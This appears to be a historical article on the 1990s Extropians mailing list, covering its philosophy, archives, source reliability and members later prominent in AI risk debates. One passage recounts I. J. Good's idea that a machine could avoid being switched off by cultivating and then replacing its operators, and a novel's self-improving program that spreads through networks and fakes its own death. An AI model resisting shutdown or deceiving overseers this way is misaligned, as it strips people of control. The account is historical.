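# The Extropians mailing list and the early debate about superintelligence

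## What was the Extropians mailing list?

The Extropians mailing list was an email forum that the programmer Perry Metzger started in 1991. Its members expected science and technology to remove most of the limits on human life, including ageing and death, and they argued about how and how soon that would happen. They discussed subjects ranging from freezing dead bodies to private law and digital money. Much of the argument was about whether people could copy their minds into computers, whether a computer could one day outthink all of humanity, and what goals such a machine would have. Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later shaped the study of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), took part during the 1990s.

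The list's name comes from extropianism, a philosophy developed from the late 1980s by Max More, a British-born philosopher living in Los Angeles. More's Extropy Institute, a small non-profit, owned the list.

### How the list worked

When a subscriber sends a message to a mailing list's address, a program forwards it to all the subscribers, and replies go to all of them too. Mail programs put "Re:" before the subject of a reply, so a thread, or chain of replies, usually keeps its original subject even when the topic changes. Members put "META:" at the start of the subject line for posts about the list itself.

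Replies on the Extropians list went to every subscriber unless the writer typed in a private address by hand. David McFadzean (1996), who managed the list from that year, explained this in the welcome file for new subscribers, which he reposted under the heading *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. Disagreements therefore took place, by default, in front of hundreds of readers. *Extropians*, the archive's subject index, lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, more than fifty a day, on subjects including a new supercomputer and the Darwin Awards.

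### Extropian philosophy

On 25 July 1996, More posted version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's founding statement, because many newer subscribers might never have read it (More, 1996). He defined extropy, which extropians want to increase, as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. The word is a counterpart to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and the Extropy Institute later described extropy as a metaphor, not a real force.

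Max More set out five principles, including "Boundless Expansion", "Self-Transformation" and "Intelligent Technology". He called for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and expansion into space under the first, and for each person to improve in body and mind, by experiment if necessary, under the second. Technology was the means. He hoped people would become posthuman, meaning potentially immortal and far beyond present humans in physical and mental capacity. He called this outlook transhumanist, a term for the view that humanity can and should use technology to go beyond its present biological form.

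The remaining two principles matter most for the debate about superhuman machines. Under "Dynamic Optimism", Extropians were to expect success and work for it. More rejected the belief that God, the state or extraterrestrials would deliver a good future, because people who believe it sit and wait. Extropians could acknowledge problems, but these were "not allowed to dominate our thinking and our direction". More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of making irresponsible doomsday predictions. He did favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he offered no test for when a technology is too dangerous to build, and where he discussed risk at any length he wanted individuals free to weigh it for themselves. That approach suits someone trying a drug on their own body, but it gives much less guidance on an invention whose failure would harm everyone.

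"Spontaneous Order" set out More's politics. A spontaneous order arises from many separate choices without a designer, as prices do in a market. More argued that prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather, that coercion is unacceptable even "for the purported 'good of the whole'", and that society was moving beyond democracy towards a system in which many independent agents share power. This is radical libertarianism, and the books More recommended alongside it included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for replacing government with markets, and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

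Two years later the politics had softened. In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) listed seven principles, replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", and declined to treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. He also changed "Dynamic Optimism" to "Practical Optimism".

Hanson, an economist, doubted that More's attitudes were what held the group together. *Re: The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) quotes his guess that members mainly shared technical understanding and "a genuine excitement and willingness to think carefully" about the future. Hanson suggested a survey with a control group, and More asked whether Hanson was offering to run it. McFadzean was also cautious about what subscribers believed, noting in his welcome file that many called themselves libertarians but some wanted no label.

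### The Extropy Institute

The movement's magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988, before the movement had an organisation or a mailing list. More and the law scholar Tom Bell then founded the Extropy Institute. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the founding to 1990, but that date is uncertain because the same account puts the first conferences in 1992, two years too early.

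By March 1997, American members paid the Institute $30 a year for a newsletter, *Exponent*, and discounts on conferences and back issues. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) called the mailing list the Institute's most popular service. The magazine was about to move to the web.

The conferences brought established scientists into the same rooms as the list's regulars. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* records five, all in California:

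| Conference | Keynote speaker |
|---|---|
| Extro 1, Sunnyvale, 1994 | Hans Moravec, roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Extro 2, Santa Monica, 1995 | Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Extro 3, San Jose, 1997 | Eric Drexler, theorist of nanotechnology |
| Extro 4, Berkeley, 1999 | Max More |
| Extro 5, San Jose, 2001 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist |

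The panels covered topics debated on the list. In 1997 Minsky, Hanson and three others discussed whether AI would arrive gradually or as a break in history. In 2001 Yudkowsky sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". The board closed the Institute in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete.

### From private list to public forum

Several statements put the list's founding in 1991. Harry Shapiro (1993), then the list's administrator, signed messages in April 1993 with a line describing it as private communication for extropians "since 1991". More gave the same year in his 1997 information sheet. His one less certain statement was in *Re: Nextropians*, where More (1999) wrote "1991 or 1992". Shapiro's signature deserves the most weight because he was using it within two years of the founding. More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that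 Metzger was the founder, and More (1996) recalled in *Re: History/archive of list* that Metzger handed the list over very soon afterwards.

At first the list was private. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that subscribers needed the writer's permission to forward a message to anyone outside the list, which let people speak with some confidence that their employers would not hear what they said. Max More agreed that this was one reason the list had been private.

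Members also paid, though apparently not from the beginning. In September 1993, Ray Cromwell (1993), a student who had written the list's custom software with Shapiro, described a yearly fee of $5 to $10 as a proposal in *Re: META: Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!*, a message to another list. The fee was meant to cover the cost of the space the Institute rented on a commercial computer. Cromwell favoured a scheme in which each subscriber would receive an account in electronic money, spend it on digital postage, and trade what was left with other members. Some kind of charge did follow, since Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quotes another member, Harvey Newstrom, who remembered a "paid-members-only list".

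The list then shrank. Timothy May (1996) wrote in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* that for most of 1993 it had carried more messages a day than the Cypherpunks list, a busy forum on encryption to which he also belonged. He and Metzger had both left by early 1994. May had heard that by January 1996 the list was carrying fewer than one message a day. In *Re: Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996), a former subscriber blamed faulty software, saying the administrators had been unable to put him back on the list after he changed address. Neither man was receiving the list when he wrote, so the figure is hearsay.

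The list appears to have opened to the public in July 1996. On 25 July More announced that it "has now moved to its new server", and four days later McFadzean (1996), in *Re: META: Majordomo list commands*, posted instructions for Majordomo, the standard program it had adopted. On 3 August More wrote that the list had always been private, "but now it's not", and in a second message that day, *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) dated the public archive to a couple of weeks earlier. That October, in *Re: Mailing List Effectiveness*, a member still described the list as only recently more open. *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998), posted in August of that year, places the change "a little over three years ago", or mid-1995, but it is a recollection and seems to be about a year off. It also says that the list dropped its fee when it moved to a new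 computer and adopted Majordomo. The fee therefore probably ended in July 1996 too, although only the 1998 statement connects it with the opening.

More (1998) announced another division of the list in May 1998, in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*. The main list would be open to anyone, including "anti-Extropian" readers, and allow debate on any subject. A second list would serve paying members of the Institute who wanted to take the basic values for granted. The main list continued as extropy-chat, now known as ExI-Chat, from 2003. The evidence for that date is thinner than for the others and comes from Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, which notes that the renamed list's official archive begins in October 2003.

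### The ideas members argued about

The welcome file gave new subscribers a reading list and advice from Hal Finney, a programmer and long-standing member. He warned that immortality or a world without governments might seem absurd to anyone who had not read the books, and that a page or two of email could not make the case for such ideas.

Uploading was among the strangest of these ideas. An upload is a person's mind running as software copied from the brain, and members used the same word for the act of making one. Moravec had described the process in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation that behaves identically, until the skull is empty and the patient is still thinking, now inside the machine. Many extropians accepted the story's underlying assumption that a mind is a pattern of activity that could run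 on other hardware. Many also favoured cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology will revive them.

They looked to nanotechnology for the revival. On the list, the word meant machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves, the subject of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). If each machine can build another, their number can keep doubling, and a few machines can quickly grow into enormous productive power. Drexler foresaw cheap goods and the repair of damaged cells. He also warned of weapons and of self-copying machines that nobody could stop.

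A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Members also called it an "SI" or a "Power", a word from the science fiction of the mathematician Vernor Vinge. One broad route to superintelligence was intelligence amplification, which meant raising the intelligence of existing people with drugs, implants or uploading. The other was to build an AI. More's principles leaned towards a mixture, in which humans would eventually merge with their intelligent machines, and the extropians themselves would become the superior minds of the future.

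The AI route had its own vocabulary. In recursive self-improvement, a mind uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, then uses its greater intelligence to improve itself again. Yudkowsky gave the name "seed AI" to a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code, which could improve this way from modest initial abilities. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which might take hours or decades.

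Members disputed the meaning of "singularity" for years. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* used it for the point at which technology creates minds smarter than human ones, after which people can no longer foresee events because they cannot understand the minds shaping them. In 1996, More used the word more loosely, for a time when everything would be changing too fast for anyone to see past it. General acceleration could bring that about without any superhuman mind. He attributed even this view to "some of us", and dropped the word "singularity" from the matching passage in 1998. His 1996 reading list included Vinge only as a writer of fiction.

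### How outsiders saw the group

On 26 March 1995, the British newspaper *The Observer* put the extropians on the cover of its magazine. For *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan (1995) spent a Sunday at a members' meeting in a Los Angeles flat, where a man who went by Jay Prime Positive described the several bodies, at least one of them female, that he would like to use after uploading. McClellan reported that the extropians had a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and adopted names. More was born Max O'Connor. He proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air as a cure for pollution.

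The article's subheading describes a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", and much of the piece is affectionate mockery. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list. He found that the Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that the Institute was only just getting by. But McClellan also found More calm and hard to argue with, and remarked that scientists in respectable American laboratories were trading the same ideas. He saw that the group's real meeting place was the list, where the most committed members posted long tracts every night.

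He took his material from interviews and the Sunday meeting and quoted none of those tracts. He mentioned Hanson's theories about uploading, but the article never mentions AI.

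## What survives of the list, and how far can it be trusted?

The public record of the list is large and nearly continuous from July 1996 on, but only scraps are public from the five years before that. The long tracts that McClellan described members posting every night in early 1995 are not in any public archive.

### The public archives

The list's software copied messages to a public website. On 31 December 2002, Ziana Astralos answered a member's question by listing three versions of the archive: the original, a searchable one from Javien (a company linked to McFadzean), and a bulletin-board version added that April. Astralos wrote that any of them might miss a few messages "for whatever reason", so a message missing from one version may still be in another.

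Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had taken part in the list's technical discussions, put a copy of the archive online in April 2012. He announced it in a comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of ideas about dangerous AI that Luke Muehlhauser posted under the name lukeprog. Dai had noticed that the original site was set to keep search engines from indexing it, so its posts did not show up in Google and anyone who had searched there for the origin of an idea could easily have missed them.

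A message of 31 December 2002 survives from the old list, and extropy-chat's own archive starts in October 2003, so the gap between them is at most about nine months. The newer list's software removes attachments and leaves a notice in their place. One such notice appears at the end of *ANNOUNCE*, the letter in which Natasha Vita-More (2006) told members that the Extropy Institute was closing.

The easiest way to read both archives is a searchable explorer that Boyd Kane built with the AI model Claude. It first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors. Kane later added extropy-chat, which brought the total to 256,000 messages spanning 20 years. A reader can follow a thread, list one author's messages, or look at a map that places similar messages close together. The topic tags depend on keywords, so a message that makes a familiar argument in unfamiliar words may have no tag for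 it. Kane also tidied the lines that show who is replying to whom, which makes threads easier to read, but anyone quoting a message should check it against an older copy.

### Why the first five years are missing

Yudkowsky learned of the gap in June 1999. He had the impression that the list started in 1996, but Newstrom told him that it was older, that its rules had forbidden members to copy postings to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. On 16 June, in *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and complained that the list had thrown away source material for "the SCHOOLBOOKS of the future". More replied the same day, "Eliezer, relax!" He wrote that he had practically everything since the beginning and believed that at least a couple of other people did too.

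The early messages still existed in 1999, but in private hands. On 3 August 1996, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More wrote that there was "no archive for the first five years of the list". Eight days later, in *Re: Old Extropians Archives*, he wrote that he had almost all the postings from those years, mostly on floppy disks. He must have meant in the first message that there was no public archive, so that message can mislead anyone who reads it alone.

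Freeman pointed out in August 1996 that anyone who published the private list's old messages would have to get consent from "a ton of people" or take the blame for not getting it. He concluded that anything of value on the list was "essentially lost". In *Old Extropians Archives*, Hanson (1996) proposed that one volunteer collect members' private files and their permission to publish, and that a program then delete everything written by people who had not agreed, including passages quoted by others. More backed the plan and suggested that helpers track down former members. He accepted that cutting out quotations would leave some messages "slightly puzzling". Nobody seems to have finished the job. In June 2000, Finney wrote in *Re: PR disasters* that no publishable record of the early discussions existed.

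Members remembered the rule differently. In 2000 Finney recalled a stricter rule than Newstrom or Freeman did, under which members could not even store one another's messages without permission, though he guessed that some had kept partial archives anyway. But in August 1996 Finney had told the whole list that he was rereading very old posts and had archives of his own, and More and Hanson had mentioned theirs just as openly. If there was ever a rule against storing messages, members did not take it very seriously.

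Finney thought the rule was mostly meant to stop people from censoring themselves for fear that their words would be held against them later. If he was right, the gap distorts the record as well as shortening it, because the missing years are the ones when members believed they were talking among themselves. By October 1996, McFadzean's welcome file was warning new subscribers that their posts would go into a public archive and that others might forward them.

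In 2006 Finney wrote that the original list had "a policy of quasi-secrecy with regard to list archives", and that much of its discussion had been lost as a result. Giulio Prisco, another member, quoted the remark in a 2014 article for CryptoCoinsNews. Finney added that many members remembered those discussions as among the most dynamic they had ever encountered. Tom Bell, writing as T.0. Morrow, recalled "a bad infection of argumentative and poorly-informed subscribers" in the early 1990s. He described it in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?* in June 1999, and told members not to grieve for a "lost golden age".

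### What fills part of the gap

*Extropy* magazine is the most substantial public source for the years before 1996. Prisco, who writes Turing Church, maintains scans of all seventeen issues, though some are not yet searchable. Neural's *Extropy n.2*, a catalogue entry for a 1993 issue, lists "Pigs in cyberspace" by Moravec, an article by Finney on electronic cash and one by J. Storrs Hall on computers built with nanotechnology. A printed issue is good evidence that an author had reached a position by a certain year but poor evidence of how they reached it, because the magazine printed finished articles, while the first attempts and the objections appeared on the list.

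Other pieces survive because members belonged to more than one list. Cromwell's 1993 description of the proposed fee is public because he sent it elsewhere, and the Cypherpunks archive has a table of posting statistics that Wilson forwarded there (*Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, 1994). These documents are better evidence than recollections because they were written at the time. But they survive by chance, and they are about how the list was run, not superintelligence.

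Members' own websites and files supply a little more. Hanson's site, for instance, has a copy of McClellan's article. Finney reread his old messages in August 1996 and found an early version of More's principles that had "Cooperative Diversity" in place of "Spontaneous Order" and "Intelligent Technology." His description of that version is public, but the message he was reading is not.

Private collections also reflect their owners' tastes. In January 2001 Brian Atkins asked for an extensive archive of the list. He was director of the Singularity Institute, the AI organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded the year before. One member offered about 1,000 recent messages, but had thrown away perhaps half or two-thirds of the total as insignificant. Atkins replied that he wanted something relatively complete, going back through all of 1996.

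### How a surviving message can mislead

The earliest message in the archive arguing that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence shows only that its sender had made the argument by that date. The sender may not have been the first to make it, even among list members, because others might have been making the same point in private since 1991.

Even a message's date needs checking. According to *Extropians By Subject*, the messages in the folder for August 2000 run from 25 July 1996 to 7 February 2036. The sender's computer normally dates an email, so a badly set clock can move a message by decades. The 1996 date might have another cause, such as an old message filed in the wrong month. But More announced the list's new server on 25 July 1996, so if the date is a clock error, a reader who sorted the whole archive by date would find a message from 2000 among the first that the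 public could read.

Time zones cause smaller errors. One copy of More's "Eliezer, relax!" message gives the time as 20:48 Pacific time, and another gives it as 21:48 Mountain time. An hour's difference can reverse the order of two messages in a fast thread.

Some copies of messages are missing the author's name. One copy of the June 2000 message about the old archive policy lacks the name, the signature and the last word of a sentence. Atkins (2000), in *Pseudonymous lists Re: PR disasters*, quoted the entire message the next day. His quotation includes the missing word, "discussion", and ends with the signature "Hal", so the author was almost certainly Finney. Atkins's reply is also missing the name of a website he recommended. A historian who relies on a single damaged copy may credit an idea to the wrong person, especially where a reply mixes quoted text with new text.

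Subject lines are a poor guide to what the messages discuss. The August 2000 index includes "(no subject)" and "No nanotech before AI)", which looks like the end of a longer subject line. None of that month's subject lines contains the word "superintelligence", but members could have discussed it under any of several hundred headings. Anyone claiming that nobody had raised a point before therefore has to read the messages as well as the index.

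Members also put arguments on web pages and linked to them. Most of those links no longer work, and some copies of the messages are missing the addresses. For example, in *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, from June 1999, More directed readers to his earliest suggestion for the list's future, but the address is missing from one copy. The explorer links to the Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages. If no version of a page survives there or elsewhere, a historian may know that a member made an argument but not what it was.

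The archive is an even worse guide to influence, because it does not record who read the list. Prisco wrote that Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, mostly read the list and only occasionally posted. Someone who repeated an argument from the list years later might have read it there without ever posting, so their absence from the archive does not prove that they thought of it independently.

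The number of messages the archive shows for a person may also be a poor guide to their importance in the list's history. In *Diminishing degrees of separation*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) recalled that friends had asked him whether Perry Metzger ever posted. He looked through the old archive by author, found a single message from 1997 and took Metzger for an outsider. He later discovered, using Javien's search, that Metzger had founded the list. He admitted that he would have thought Metzger "an out-and-out nut case" if Metzger had told him so over dinner.

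Some of the debate took place in private email. Under the rules in the welcome file, members had to take quarrels off the list and could not announce publicly that they would stop answering someone. When a thread breaks off, the last writer may have won the argument, or the two sides may have carried on in private, so silence is very weak evidence that someone conceded.

Some archived posts could also be forgeries. In June 2000 the member Spike Jones argued that nobody should have to answer for an archived post, because anyone could have inserted it under a false name with a false early date. Anders Sandberg, another regular, replied in *Re: PR disasters* that this was logical but would be useless against a hostile opponent. Jones also suggested, in *Re: "Raping the planets" and other PR disasters*, that members post scrambled versions of their old messages to spoil keyword searches. An early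 message that nobody answered deserves suspicion, but a long public thread, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's exchange about the morals of a superintelligence, is much more trustworthy because a forger would have had to fake the replies as well.

### Two later uses of the material

Muehlhauser barely used the archive in the timeline he published in March 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute. He traced ideas about dangerous AI from an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler to Vinge's 1993 essay. He gave the list one paragraph, where he wrote that members had proposed "many important new ideas" that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed, but he cited no messages. He also wrote that discussions from before 1998 were private, which would exclude about a year and a half of public debate. When Dai pointed out that the archive included 1996 and 1997, Muehlhauser replied, "I probably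 got the year wrong."

The rest of the timeline is more useful because it shows how much people had worked out before the list existed. The British mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing ever better machines in 1959. In 1970 he explained that cutting the power might not stop one, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* has a program that improves itself, spreads through computer networks and fakes its own death. An extropian who made any of these points in 1996 was not the first, but may well have reached it without reading Good or Ryan. Muehlhauser hoped the history would help people judge how often the same idea is reached independently, and would reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

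Maxwell Tabarrok read the archived messages for *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). He was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) the list's members had already covered in 1996.

The archive can support that claim, which is about what members discussed, not who first thought of the idea. But the date needs some care, because the available archive begins only in late July 1996. Many ideas will therefore seem to arrive that year even if members took them up earlier.

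Tabarrok also names Minsky and Drexler among the prominent extropians. Both gave keynote speeches at the Institute's conferences, but that doesn't show that either argued on the list. Tabarrok's companion article looks back at forecasts that Drexler, Nick Szabo and five others made in 1995, including dates for indefinite lifespans and for machines that consume asteroids and reproduce. Because 1995 is among the years missing from the public archive, he could not have found the original forecasts there.

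## Who took part, and where did they go next?

Popular accounts of the list do not distinguish between people who argued there for years, people who dropped in once or twice, and famous scientists whom the regulars read and hoped to meet. These groups are easy to confuse because "member" could mean someone who paid the Extropy Institute's yearly fee or someone who only subscribed to the list. When More posted the Institute's new membership rates in March 1997, he explained that a number of subscribers did not have them.

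### Regulars, visitors and invited names

The regulars knew one another well. In *RE: comparisons with other lists*, Barbara Lamar (2001) described a core of people who had been around for a year or more, and a few left from the early days. If one of them went quiet, others tried to find out what had happened. Most subscribers, though, wrote rarely or never. The figures Wilson forwarded in June 1994 show that 21 people sent 24 messages during a quiet spell. Those 21 people were a small fraction of the readership McClellan reported the next year.

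Visitors usually came for a particular purpose. In June 1999 Alex Heard, an editor at *Wired*, asked subscribers why personal flying machines and head transplants had not arrived yet. In one reply, *Re: Question from Wired magazine*, Michael Lorrey (1999) introduced himself as a libertarian-leaning extropian from New Hampshire. Vinge was a much more important visitor. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 the discussion moved to the list, where anyone could join in.

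Hanson published the names of all 34 people he invited to give their opinions, 21 of whom never did. He invited Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, I. J. Good and the physicist Freeman Dyson, as well as regulars on the mailing list such as Dan Clemmensen and Eugene Leitl. An invitation shows only that Hanson wanted someone's opinion, not that the person belonged to the mailing list.

Members sometimes talked about inviting people but didn't do it. In *Nanotechnology*, dated 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He explained that many subscribers had talked of introducing this person to the group, but nobody had done it because "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

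### Were Minsky, Drexler and Moravec members?

Several accounts suggest that Minsky, Drexler and Moravec were involved with the Extropians. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel named all three as figures behind the movement. Boyd Kane's announcement of his archive explorer, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Minsky and Drexler. The sociologist James Hughes called Moravec a board member of the Extropians in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). Even if Hughes was right, being a board member would not show that Moravec wrote to the list.

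List members wrote about Moravec as an outside author. In April 1997 Leitl (1997), in *FYI*, copied to the Extropians a post from another list, whose writer had asked Moravec about his next book and shared the answer. If Moravec had been a regular on the Extropians list, members would probably have heard this from him directly. Three years later Bradbury (2000), in *Moravec article available*, recommended one of his articles as "a great intro piece for the newbies".

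Moravec and Hanson argued in a journal, not on the list, about whether AI needed more computing power or more knowledge (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson wanted a more scholarly argument, and Moravec replied that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". That may best explain why he kept away from a forum where people argued for their ideas every day. His closest documented ties to the group are his conference speech and two articles in *Extropy*, which Reboil's *Extropy* lists.

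Members admired Drexler even more. In December 2000 Anders Sandberg joked that they cited Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* like scripture, and Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Nanotech* that "It *is* a bible." Drexler spoke at two of the conferences, but none of this shows that he took part in the list's debates.

Minsky may have visited the list occasionally, but there is no good evidence that he was a regular. In September 2001 someone posted a news story, *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense*, in which he complained that he could not find 20 people to attend a conference on common-sense reasoning. One reply includes a passage from a draft of his book *The Emotion Machine*. Minsky could have sent the reply himself, but the draft was on his website, where anyone could copy it.

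Any of the three could also have posted before the public archive begins, so they may have been members, but this is unproven. "Speaker", "author" and "influence" are safer descriptions.

### Who the members were

McClellan described the movement as made up of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Chris Rasch (2001), a subscriber, gave much the same picture in *Re: anybody out there?*, though he admitted his evidence was anecdotal. In 1996, Max More thought many Extropians were INTP or ENTP, but called the measure crude. These are two of the sixteen types in a popular personality test, and both are associated with abstract reasoning.

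The best figures for where people lived come from E. Shaun Russell, the Institute's operations officer. In *Re: Local Groups Wanted!*, Russell (2001) broke down by location everyone who had been a paying member in the previous two years. About 87% lived in the United States, including 32% of the total in California. Canada had 5%, England 2.5% and Germany 1.8%. Russell warned that Sweden and Australia had many more extropians who had never paid.

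The debates about superintelligence were more international than the membership. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes Sandberg as a neuroscience student in Sweden. Bostrom was at the London School of Economics when he wrote *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997). Damien Broderick was Australian, den Otter posted from a Dutch address, and Leitl's signature in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003) gives map coordinates in Munich. These are five of the thirteen people in the table below.

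Few members were women. In February 2001 Russell said that women made up 12.6% of paying members. Amara Graps, an astronomer who had guessed 20–30%, pointed out that the count left her out because she had not paid. She and Russell remembered that about a third of the people at conferences were women. Rasch suspected that many of them had come to indulge a partner's eccentric interests, but that did not match what Graps had seen. Hughes reported that in an early 2002 poll of list participants, more than 80% were men and 8% gave their gender as "other". If both figures describe the same respondents, fewer than 12% were women.

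Kathryn Aegis (1998) offered an explanation in *Re: Where are the Women?* When she became the first woman to post to a separate transhumanist list, at least fifteen men told her they did not want women there, and two asked the list's owner to remove her. Other men defended her. Over the next two years, many women wrote to her who had read that list and the Extropians list without posting and then left. Most complained of misogyny, and some had received crude advances from subscribers. Aegis heard only from women who chose to write to her, so we cannot tell from their letters how common such treatment was, but the letters suggest that the Extropians list lost some people before they had posted anything.

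The 2002 poll also asked about politics:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Libertarian or anarchist | 56% |
| Liberal to left, in the American sense | 18% |
| Other | 15% |
| Apolitical | 7% |
| Conservative or moderate, in the American sense | 5% |

More than half of the respondents were also under 30. The poll covers only people who chose to answer, and Hughes, who reported it, was arguing that transhumanism should move away from libertarianism. Even so, the list's politics were plainly unusual. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) partly to cover a wider range of politics. In 2003, only 11% of its members called themselves libertarian and another 4% anarcho-capitalist, according to Hughes's *Politics of the WTA* (2006). But almost a fifth of the Extropians who answered the 2002 poll were on the left, so an argument on the list did not necessarily come from a libertarian.

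### Cypherpunks, digital money and cryonics

The cypherpunks wanted to use encryption to protect privacy and weaken governments' control over individuals. This appealed to Extropians who hoped that voluntary order could replace the state, and many people belonged to both groups. Wilson forwarded the 1994 statistics to the Cypherpunks list to tease Tim May about how quiet the Extropians had become without him. Romana Machado, an Apple engineer whom McClellan interviewed, had released Stego, a free program that hid a message in the least noticeable parts of another file.

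Three regulars later designed forerunners of Bitcoin. Wei Dai came to the Extropians from the Cypherpunks list. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his posts there to 1994–1996 and his posts on the Extropians list to 1997–2003, but it mainly counts threads he started, so it may miss earlier replies. *Wei Dai*, a page on his own site, describes his b-money scheme as a way for people using untraceable pseudonyms to pay one another and enforce contracts without outside help. Nick Szabo proposed bit gold. Hal Finney, who had helped develop the encryption program PGP, built a currency called RPOW from proofs of work, which are evidence that a computer has carried out a demanding calculation.

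In October 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on Perry Metzger's Cryptography list. Finney was the first person to receive a bitcoin payment. Prisco reported in CryptoCoinsNews that Finney, Szabo and Dai had each denied rumours that he was Nakamoto. Prisco suspected that Nakamoto had at least read the Extropians list, though he gave no evidence.

Sandberg told Prisco that members had discussed using smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer enforces, to run a system of private law. Szabo's example at the 2001 conference was a car key that works only while the buyer keeps up the payments. Sandberg also remembered worries that tiny mechanical computers built with nanotechnology would break the codes that all this depended on. Prisco collected these memories after Bitcoin had become famous, which may have made the debates about money look more central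 than they were.

The ties to cryonics were at least as close. In December 1991, More had a regular column on "immortalist philosophy" in *Cryonics*, the magazine of Alcor, the leading cryonics organisation. According to McClellan, More had been the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, and *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) records that he founded its English branch. Many others came to the movement through cryonics, including Regina Pancake, a maker of film props who, after a car crash, arranged to be frozen. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the list's subscribers had signed up for cryonics, although the question was on a draft survey that Rasch and others discussed in February 2001.

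Cryonics gave members a personal stake in the distant future. When McClellan asked about the environment, More said that extropians planned to be around to live in it. "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about," he said. "It's ourselves." Someone who expects to wake up in a world run by superintelligent machines has a similar reason to care what goals those machines have.

### The main voices

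The table lists the people who did most to shape the debate about superintelligence. The dates are based on surviving records of messages or other activity, so a person may well have posted earlier or later.

| Person | Active on the list | Work and place at the time | Stood for | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max More | 1991 to at least 2014 | Philosopher and president of the Extropy Institute, Los Angeles | Gradual merging of people and machines | Ran Alcor, then joined another cryonics organisation |
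| Robin Hanson | By 1996 to at least 2000 | Social scientist at Caltech, then Berkeley, then George Mason University | Economic limits on sudden change | Stayed at George Mason; wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), on a society of uploads |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | By 1996 to at least 2000 | Self-taught teenager; from 2000, research fellow at the Singularity Institute | Building a self-improving AI quickly | Became a leading opponent of building superintelligence |
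| Nick Bostrom | Late 1990s | Philosopher in London, later at Yale | Careful choice of a superintelligence's values | Founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| Hal Finney | Before 1996 to at least 2004 | Programmer, California | Predicting at least some of what superhuman minds would do | Worked on digital money; frozen by Alcor in 2014 |
| Wei Dai | 1997–2003 | Cryptographer | Privacy, and close questioning of others' reasoning | Runs a software company; writes about AI safety |
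| Anders Sandberg | Mid-1990s to at least 2014 | Neuroscience student, Sweden | A transhumanism open to any politics | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Nick Szabo | 1990s | Computer scientist | Contracts and property enforced by computers | Designed bit gold |
| Damien Broderick | Late 1990s onwards | Novelist and critic, Australia | "The Spike", his name for the singularity | Published a new edition of *The Spike* in 2001 |
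| Eugene Leitl | 1996 to at least 2003 | Munich | Machine minds that evolve instead of being written by hand | Stayed on the successor list |
| Dan Clemmensen | Late 1990s | Not known | An early singularity, from people working closely with computers | No known later role |
| Billy Brown | Late 1990s | Not known | Took part in the debates about takeoff | No known later role |
| den Otter | By 1998 | The Netherlands | Uploading people before anyone builds an AI | No known later role |

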